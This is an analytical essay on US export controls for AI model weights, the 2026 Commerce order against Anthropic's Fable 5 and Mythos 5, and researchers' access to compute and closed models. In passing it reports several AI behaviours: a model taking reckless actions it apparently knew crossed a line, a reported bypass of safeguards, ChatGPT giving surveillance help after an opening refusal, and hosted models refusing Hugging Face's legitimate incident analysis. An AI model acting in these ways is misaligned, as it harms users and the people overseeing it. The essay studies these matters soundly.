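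Many exports don't need a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Unlisted items usually don't need one unless they are going to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or certain military or weapons projects. So a laboratory whose work comes under the regulations hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but it then has to check who receives what.

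### Published information and fundamental research

Universities can usually skip those checks because the regulations exclude most open science. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through a public website, an open conference, a library or a subscription that anyone can buy. The exclusion also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that authors send to co-authors or journal reviewers, at home or abroad, if they intend to make the material public.

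Officials have read the rule quite literally. GovInfo (2011) includes an official answer, since replaced, to someone who wanted to send a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology to a colleague overseas. Under that answer, a thesis that wasn't readily available in the university library didn't count as public, so the author needed a licence or an exception to send it unless the work was fundamental research.

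Export controls still apply to two kinds of file after publication: some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS added the gun files in 2020. People mostly run these files rather than read them, as they do with most model weights, so BIS has a precedent if it ever wants to keep published weights under control.

Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which applies before anything is public. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and widely shared, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The regulations don't cover technology or software from such research if the researchers intend to publish it, so a foreign student can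 work on unfinished results without a licence. The section covers both government-funded and private research, but doesn't mention model weights.

The exclusion reflects a Cold War compromise. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still in force. According to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), the directive keeps the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the research.

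The directive doesn't override export controls, though universities often cite it as though it guaranteed their freedom. It allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Another president could also replace the directive, because it is a presidential policy. A laboratory's protection comes mainly from the wording of the regulations.

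### Losing the exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion depends on researchers being free to publish, and they can give up that freedom in a contract. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper before publication only to check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, or if a university briefly delays a paper to protect a patent. But if the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the work is subject to the regulations until the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.

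According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, scientists also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the research team's citizenship. A professor who agrees with a sponsor, as a precaution, to keep foreign students off a sensitive project gives up the exclusion that would have let those students take part without a licence.

Government-funded research can still qualify for the exclusion. BIS distinguishes specific national security controls in a grant from general reminders. If the agency can refuse permission to publish, or bars non-citizens from the project, the results qualify only after the researchers have met all such conditions and are free to publish. A clause noting that export laws apply, or that the government may classify information, does not affect whether the results qualify.

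Researchers can also lose the exclusion without signing anything. Under BIS's notes, results become subject to the regulations once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them "restricted or proprietary". The reason doesn't matter, so a scientist who withholds a model because it might help someone make a weapon is treated like a company guarding a trade secret.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* warns that controlled information a laboratory receives for a project stays controlled even if the laboratory can publish every result. It also says the exclusion doesn't apply to software whose provider limits access.

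### Where model weights fit

Weights could count as technology, because they are information that people need to run a model. They could also count as software, in which case they look more like object code than source code. People who deny that weights are protected speech use the same comparison, but in a laboratory it would mean that sharing weights with a foreign student is not a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. Sending a copy abroad is an export either way.

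BIS classified model weights as technology in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule put them in a new category, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence worldwide, with some exceptions, for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

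The category did not cover published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the note that exempted them and argues that such exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That is a little harsh, because most American companies with models of this size had commercial reasons to keep them closed, and the control would have applied to those models. But a developer could have escaped the control by publishing the weights, which would have made them available to everyone, including the foreign governments that worried BIS.

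The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but nobody had to comply before 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts treat the announcement as a repeal. BIS formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS states in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced".

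The control list currently has no entry for model weights. The regulations don't cover published weights, or weights from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Other unpublished weights on an American server are probably subject to the regulations as unlisted technology, so most transfers need a licence only if the country, recipient or use requires one. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

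### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for all customers that night.

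BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The agency doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

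The two sides still disagree about what justified the letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

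Outsiders couldn't judge between these accounts because the government published no evidence. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If they did, removing Fable 5 would have protected very little.

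The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

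On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

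### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but does not receive the weights. Commerce treated giving foreigners this kind of access as an export, contrary to its earlier position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

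One government argument that deserves an answer is that access to a model may, through distillation, eventually give away some of what its weights contain. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, BIS has never treated a theoretical chance of obtaining technology as a release. With enough effort, people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts object code.

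The other argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that an answer could itself count as technology if it contained information necessary for something the regulations control, such as equipment or software for cyber attacks. This is more convincing, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To justify that broader control, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, such as recipes and homework help.

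Commerce had a better case against letting Anthropic's foreign engineers handle the weights. Its case on ordinary customers was weak, and its case for applying a rule about military intelligence to every foreigner in the world was the weakest. Harvard Law Review also considers whether Fable 5 was exempt as published software. That seems doubtful, because anyone could buy a subscription but that did not give them a copy of the model.

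No court settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

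BIS hasn't given up the power it claimed. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler replied that companies had now seen that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they refused, according to S&P Global. However, a letter can only cover items subject to the regulations, and published weights are not. This partly explains why the government could cut off a model that Anthropic was able to recall but had no similar way to restrict models whose weights were already public.

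### Laboratories with foreign students

The shutdown affected everyone in a laboratory equally because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities. If it had been able to, an American student could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian at the next desk lost access. Universities would find that harder to manage than a complete shutdown, because many doctoral students in computer science come from abroad and a laboratory can hardly run a joint experiment if half its members aren't allowed to use the model.

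The partial restoration on 26 June did little for universities. Anthropic described the approved group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which few laboratories do. The exemption covered foreign "employees", and a doctoral student on a fellowship may not be one, so even an approved university might have needed a lawyer to decide which laboratory members qualified.

A future order might apply to organisations that use a model as well as to its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises organisations to find every tool that sends requests to a restricted model, including coding assistants and automated agents. In a laboratory, the professor may hold the account while a student's program sends the requests overnight. To comply, a university would have to know who initiated each request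 and whether its software had switched to a newer model without anyone noticing.

Laboratories couldn't have prepared for the June order, because Anthropic learned of it only when the letter arrived, and a university would have found out when the service stopped. Laboratories that depend on a hosted model can reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight alternative ready, though the results may not be comparable.

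### One project under four arrangements

Suppose a professor at an American university, who is a US citizen, is training a chemistry model with a collaborator in Toronto and a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. Nobody on the project works for a blacklisted organisation, and the work is not part of a military project.

| Arrangement | The student in the laboratory | The collaborator in Toronto |
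|---|---|---|
| The team intends to publish the weights | Can work on them without a licence | Can receive copies before publication |
| The professor decides to keep the weights private | Access is probably a deemed export to China | Sending a copy is an export to Canada |
| A sponsor can veto publication | The same, until the sponsor lifts the restriction | The same |
| The team uses a hosted model restricted to Americans | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |

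The first arrangement is the easiest. The weights, code and results come from fundamental research, and the team intends to publish them, so the student can do anything an American student could. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exclusion doesn't cover research conducted outside the United States, but the text of § 734.8 contains no such limit. The university may be acting cautiously, or it may have in mind the stricter rules on military technology, which its guidance also covers. It would still be sensible for the professor to ask before the collaborator starts training part of the model in Toronto.

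If tests show that the model is good at designing poisons and the professor decides not to release it, the team can still publish the paper, and the parts of the method it intends to publish remain excluded from the export regulations. But the weights become subject to those regulations, which treat sharing them with a Chinese student as an export to China, even if the student has already worked on them for two years.

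The student probably doesn't need a licence, because no list entry covers the weights. The university still has to confirm this, check the student's and the collaborator's affiliations, and watch for changes in the rules. If BIS listed such models, it might well require a licence for China but not for Canada. The professor could then email the weights to Toronto without a licence but would need one to share them with the student in the same building.

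The effect of a sponsor's review depends on what the sponsor can block. If a drug company contributes confidential data about its compounds and only checks that the paper doesn't disclose the data, the exclusion still applies. It no longer applies if the company can stop the team from publishing weights that would help its competitors, or if a government sponsor can withhold permission to publish. Researchers sometimes find such a clause after the work has begun and the student has already seen everything.

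Restricted hosted models cause a different problem. Suppose the professor gets access to a model like Mythos 5 to check the chemistry model for dangerous abilities, and the provider allows only American users. The professor can run the tests and share findings intended for publication, but neither the student nor the collaborator can repeat the tests. If the provider also wants to approve the paper, the team must make sure the review covers only the provider's confidential information. Otherwise the team's own results could lose their exclusion from export controls, even though the model they built would have been unrestricted without the outside test.

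### Why publishing can be easier than caution

A professor who publicly releases a model that can design poisons does not need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though Chinese military researchers could download it. If the professor instead keeps the model private, or shares it only with five trusted laboratories that promise not to pass it on, the professor must keep track of exports. Chinese military researchers would never see this restricted model, but the university would be legally responsible for the Chinese student's access to it.

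This could affect safety research such as OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, after which the company kept the altered weights private. A university that ran the same experiment and withheld the altered weights would be acting responsibly, but withholding them would make them subject to the regulations. Safety researchers often need to make such models, and they especially should not publish them.

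The legal status of delayed releases is also uncertain. A laboratory might withhold its weights for three months so that security teams can test the model first, as Z.ai did for a shorter time with GLM-5.3. BIS's notes expressly permit a short delay for patents but don't mention one for safety. If the laboratory has set a release date, it has a good argument that it still intends to publish. The argument is much weaker if the laboratory will decide whether to publish only after seeing the test results, even though testing is meant to inform that decision.

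Asking the government to test the model may not solve the problem. Research that scientists voluntarily submit to government review counts as intended for publication "when the research is released consistent with the prepublication review". This could mean that the exclusion applies during the review, provided the researchers later follow its outcome, or that it applies only after release, which would leave the foreign student's position unclear during the review. BIS could clarify in one sentence which reading is correct.

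These rules make sense for the papers and data they were designed for. A licence requirement can't keep foreigners from reading a journal article that is already in a library, and controls on publishing it would conflict with free speech. The usual argument for leaving scientists' work unregulated is that everyone benefits from open science, and that argument is also weaker when scientists keep their results secret. With model weights, however, the regulations don't distinguish between withholding them out of caution and withholding them for profit.

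For now the burden is mostly paperwork, and there is no known case of a university publishing weights to avoid it. The burden would have been heavier under the 2025 rule for a university that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The university would have needed a licence or an exception to send unpublished weights to Toronto, but not to publish them. The June order created a similar difference without any threshold. A university that offers a powerful model as a hosted service could receive a letter like Anthropic's, but one that has already published the weights could not.

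### Research security since 2021

Funders have also been adding conditions. In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which aimed to protect government-funded research from foreign misappropriation while keeping it open. The Biden administration shared that aim and directed agencies to collect more information from universities and require them to run research security programmes.

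According to Mayer Brown, in the year to March 2026 the NSF placed restrictions on awards to people and institutions associated with "malign" foreign talent programmes, which recruit scientists to pass knowledge to another country. It also made research security training compulsory. The Department of Education opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts in early 2026, and the State Department now helps assess what universities report.

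None of this changes the fundamental research exclusion. The chemistry team might be free under the export rules to share every file and still break a grant condition if the professor failed to disclose a position at a Chinese university. Under the False Claims Act, universities that don't meet the conditions they agreed to can face heavy penalties, so their administrators have reason to be stricter than the rules require.

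Congress has considered stricter rules. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done with certain foreign organisations, including Chinese universities that support defence work. The ban would apply even if the team published everything. Another proposal, which Congress did not adopt, would have made universities track some researchers, including students, after they left and report any later work for foreign organisations of concern.

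Security officials have cause for concern, because people in a laboratory can learn a great deal that never appears in its papers. Congressional investigators have also criticised joint research with Chinese institutions that the government has blacklisted. But conditions on grants do little to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. They make more sense for unpublished work and for the practical skill of training large models, which students take with them when they leave.

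### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no general rule on deemed exports. A professor in Munich who shows controlled technology to a Chinese student has usually not exported it, although EU law restricts technical assistance for certain weapons and military uses. Emailing the same technology to Toronto is an export. Most controlled technology can move freely between EU countries, so a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM has fewer transfers to worry about.

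Europe's research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. A chemistry model built to find new drugs could count as fundamental research in the United States but fall outside the exemption in Europe. The first Dutch court to hear Fouchier's case over his flu manuscript did not accept that the work was basic research.

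Britain kept export rules broadly similar to the EU's after it left. It also screens many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive technical subjects before they arrive, under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Citizens of some allied countries are exempt. A Chinese student may therefore have to wait for clearance before starting a doctorate in Britain, whereas an American university is more likely to consider whether a student needs clearance when a particular project changes. Britain and the EU both exempt technology in the public domain, but only if it can be passed on without restriction, so a European laboratory that shares its model's weights with only a few trusted partners can't rely on that exemption.

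## Access to computing power and to closed models

A laboratory that complies with every export rule may still be unable to do its research because it lacks processors or because a company won't let it use a model in the way an experiment requires. Some scholars conclude that freedom to publish is worth little to researchers who lack the means to do the research. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, warn that good ideas may fail because of where a researcher works.

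University researchers face both a shortage of money and refusals from companies, and more funding solves only the shortage. Science has always been expensive, and nobody thinks the government has censored an astronomer who doesn't get time on a shared telescope. But a company can refuse a request for access because of its subject, which looks much more like the interference that research freedom is meant to prevent, even though the First Amendment doesn't bind companies.

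### The gap in computing power

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey, with only about 50 respondents, in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four processors in papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The study examined 5,889 papers, but only about a sixth of the papers it collected gave the number of processors. When the researchers checked 140 papers with their first authors, 46% of these authors said they had used more processors than their papers reported. The true median is therefore probably somewhat higher.

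Figures from other countries are hard to compare. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 processors per 1,000 active users at the institutions it covers, or about one for every three users. That figure measures what an institution owns, while the American survey covered what one person could use at once.

Four processors are enough to fine-tune a model with several billion weights, but far too few to train one from scratch. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would need about eleven years to train Prelude 9B, the European model. By the same arithmetic, they could fine-tune a model with seven billion weights on ten million tokens in under five minutes, although in practice it would take longer. When a company or a public project publishes a model's weights, it gives universities the result of training they could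 not have done themselves.

Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models for this list by criteria such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so the list leaves out most small academic models. Universities still do most of the published research. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers with senior authors in academia and 1,425 with senior authors in industry, but only 13% of the papers dealt mainly with the initial training of models, the stage that needs the most processors.

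The gaps between universities are large too. According to Allen and Taufer, the best-funded tenth of American computing departments with doctoral programmes spent at least $28.5 million each on research in one year and at least $45.5 million the next, while spending at the bottom barely changed. In fiscal 2025, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, though its total funding was roughly the same. Shared machines, such as those in the National AI Research Resource, can help, but from 2014 to 2023, before that programme began, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems.

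It is less clear that more processors lead to better research. Hao and colleagues found that papers using more computing power tended to get more citations, but well-equipped laboratories also have better-known authors and larger networks. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading conferences on language processing. Both studies cover only completed research, so they leave out experiments that nobody attempted because they required too many processors.

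### Which research needs the weights

Researchers can usually use a hosted service to study how a product behaves. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to requests for help with surveillance. Some answers opened with a refusal but then gave substantial help, so an automated grader that looked only for refusals might have marked them as safe. Requests that looked like official or academic documents got the most help. The weights alone wouldn't have been enough for this study, because a hosted product also includes filters and hidden instructions that affect what users see.

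Other projects need a copy of the model. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes PreFer, a competition to predict who would have a child, partly from the records of an entire population. One team turned these records into short written life histories and fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on them. The records were available only inside a secure computing environment, so the team had to copy the model into it. Such projects also need computing time and a usable system. The competitors shared about 1,200 hours on four-processor machines, and one of the three teams that used graphics processors never produced a valid entry, mainly because the secure system was difficult to use.

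Researchers also need the weights to study a model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that those actions crossed a line. This is an important claim about safety, and outsiders with ordinary access can't check it. They can try to provoke the same behaviour, but they can't see the internal activity that Anthropic interpreted.

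Experiments on whether safeguards survive retraining, such as O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtered training data, also require weights that researchers can change. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the company decides which methods and data to allow. Reproducing a model from scratch requires its training data and code. Stanford HAI found that developers had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

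Open-weight models were already the most common choice in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, with Llama used more often than OpenAI's GPT models. Convenience and cost probably explain some of this, but many of the studies couldn't have used a closed model.

### Rules that companies set for researchers

Anyone who uses a hosted model accepts the provider's terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones, a restriction the company calls standard in the industry. A university that trains an open model for scientists might count as a competitor, even if it sells nothing.

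Providers also block requests on certain subjects. Fable 5 was released with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier models. When a filter is triggered, an older model takes over, which made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. Such tests assume that one model answers every question, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over partway through some science tests. The evaluators had to score the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those that both models worked on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

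Researchers who deliberately test a model's safeguards can also lose their accounts. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* states that participants must follow the company's usage policy like everyone else, and that the company acts against any organisation whose requests break the policy too often. Someone studying how people get around safeguards has to send such requests. The image service Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that it could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films.

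A provider can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its programming model, only a few days' notice that it was ending access, although about a hundred research papers had relied on Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without telling them when it did so. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. Anthropic could alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or apply a small set of retrained weights. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

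That percentage is a poor measure of the effect on research, because a laboratory that studies how to train models might send almost nothing but restricted requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' concern that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model. Suppose Fable 5 at full strength solves 90% of the tasks in a 200-task programming test. If Anthropic secretly weakens it on 40 tasks, so that it solves only half of those, researchers will record a score of 82% and mistake it for the model's full ability. Nothing in their data will show the error. If they can see which 40 tasks triggered the restriction, they can at least report them separately.

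Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up the work of other developers whose models were as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast.ai replied that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead without stopping the frontier from advancing. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports similar anger from open-model researchers and from safety experts who usually side with the company.

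Anthropic apologised on 10 June and made the restriction visible. Its apps began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software developers received a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and a wish to protect the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them. A company can reasonably decline to help its competitors, but secretly giving people worse answers is much harder to defend, because scientists can plan around a refusal but not an error they don't know about.

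### The break-in at Hugging Face

Filters can also delay urgent work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 attack by AI agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused "a large part" of the work.

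Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. The company concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run before an incident, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a filter that let everyone submit such material would also help attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refuses so little, which also worried American testers. Anthropic could have solved the refusals by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance, but the stolen credentials in the log would still have left Hugging Face's machines.

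### Structured access and a safe harbour

Some structured access goes beyond what ordinary customers get. Anthropic has given American and British government testers versions of its models without safeguards, details of how the safeguards work, and live scores from the filters that screen requests. The testers could see how close an attack had come to succeeding, while an ordinary user would see only a refusal. Anthropic has also been setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to abilities that Fable 5 blocks.

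Academics usually get much less. Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers normally provides $1,000 in credits for its standard models. It doesn't include unreleased models, and the company can reject an application without giving a reason. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption from the usage policy. The company directs people who study ways around safeguards to its bug bounty programme.

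In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing itself. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants to keep attackers from posing as researchers, and researchers could appeal against suspensions. Computer security offers a partial precedent. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

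*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "safe harbour" in another sense, to mean reduced penalties for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. That may encourage companies to invite auditors, but it doesn't protect a professor who tests a model uninvited.

Longpre and colleagues' proposal would remove a real deterrent with little burden on companies, but it only protects researchers from punishment. A company could honour it fully and still block every request on a subject, or keep its model's internals private. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reviewed policy in the EU, Britain and the United States and found that none of them required companies to give outside researchers access.

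### What companies offered academics in 2026

Companies have become much more generous with ordinary access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free accounts for 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, for the first 10,000 places, which it allocated by lottery. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 in November. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) and *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describe smaller programmes.

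| Date in 2026 | Company | What researchers get | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | A year of access similar to its $200-a-month plan, with up to four collaborators | Researchers at selected research-intensive universities |
| August | Anthropic | A year's subscription, free or $15 a month for higher limits | Scientists worldwide, with 10,000 places at first |
| October | Anthropic | Free credits for scientific projects | Researchers reached through partners, 20 of which it named |
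| November | OpenAI | ChatGPT Plus, with up to two collaborators | 50,000 eligible researchers, first come, first served |

OpenAI's November offer reaches more people than its July offer, which Axios valued at about $200 a month, but it includes a cheaper plan and fewer collaborators. These offers are useful to a biologist who wants help with data or a mathematician who wants help with a proof. They do little for someone who studies the models themselves, because none includes weights or an exemption from the filters.

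### Whether hosted access can replace open weights

A hosted model is often the better choice for scientists who use AI as a tool, because the strongest models are closed and the provider supplies the processors. For researchers who study AI itself, the choice depends on what they are trying to find out. A good structured-access programme could let outsiders examine a closed model's internals on the company's own machines, and the access given to government testers shows that companies can share a great deal without publishing weights.

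Such access can be revoked, however. When the June 2026 export directive led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5, researchers with free credits lost access along with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the directive as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models move out of open politics. A contract could guarantee researchers access for a fixed term and require the company to preserve the version they studied, but it could not override a government order.

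The other objection is that the company chooses its critics, which matters even if it blacklists no one. If the surest way to get an exemption is to work with an employee, researchers on good terms with the company will do more of the testing, and those who hope to renew their access have a reason to soften their criticism. An independent body that selected the researchers would largely solve this, provided the company couldn't veto its choices or block publication for reasons other than confidentiality and security.

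Open weights avoid both problems for any model already public, but they don't guarantee access to the next one. A study of GLM-5.2 may also reveal little about Fable 5, so researchers who want to hold the leading companies to account need access to closed models as well. Restricting Chinese open models would make researchers more dependent on those companies because, as the American Action Forum points out, it would reduce the range of models that American academics can study. The PreFer team's data could not leave a secure computer, so the team would have needed downloadable weights however generous a hosted service had been.

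## Ways of combining funding, freedom and regulation

A government that wants researchers to have models they can download, but doesn't want to help attackers, can combine funding and restriction in at least five ways:

1. Fund open AI without conditions.
2. Fund tools, data and smaller models, but no weights near the frontier.
3. Test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, whoever paid for it.
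4. Fund open models on condition that their developers test them and release them in stages.
5. Keep powerful weights private and pay for researchers to use them under supervision.

A government could adopt several of these at once, for example by testing everyone's models and also attaching conditions to its own grants.

### Funding without conditions, or up to a ceiling

Few people defend unconditional funding at every level of capability, but some come close. In comments on draft guidance from the American AI Safety Institute, Stanford HAI (2024) asked the institute to state that the guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". Interconnects calls for government help in creating better fully open models, and its author estimated in July 2025 that there were about 18 months to do so before academics would be left studying outdated ones. The companies behind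 the July 2026 letter, including Palantir according to Quartz (2026), also want public investment without restrictions on weights.

They have a practical point, since reviews take time and nearly everything governments have funded so far is too weak to be dangerous. But the economic case for the subsidy counts against them, because a grant is worthwhile if it produces something that nobody else would have released. If the grant produces a dangerous model, a ministry can't take credit for the benefit to scientists while denying that its money also helped attackers.

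The benefit and the danger of a release can come from different parts of it. With Olmo, scientists gain a lot from the data and records, while attackers gain almost nothing from the weights. The weights become more useful to attackers as a public model approaches the frontier, which is the main reason for a ceiling.

Özcan and colleagues come closest to advocating a ceiling on capability. They suggest that developers who care about openness could help people adopt existing open models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. A funder could set the ceiling at the level of the best weights already public, so that it would rise as companies released better weights.

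Interconnects's warning about outdated models is the best objection to a ceiling. Researchers who study deception or long-running agents need models that behave like the newest ones. If a funder always supports models less capable than the best freely available ones, these researchers will remain dependent on companies. A ceiling based on size or general ability also wouldn't restrict a small model with one dangerous skill.

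### The same test for everyone

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed plan for equal testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's organisation for regulating brokers under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests perhaps every quarter.

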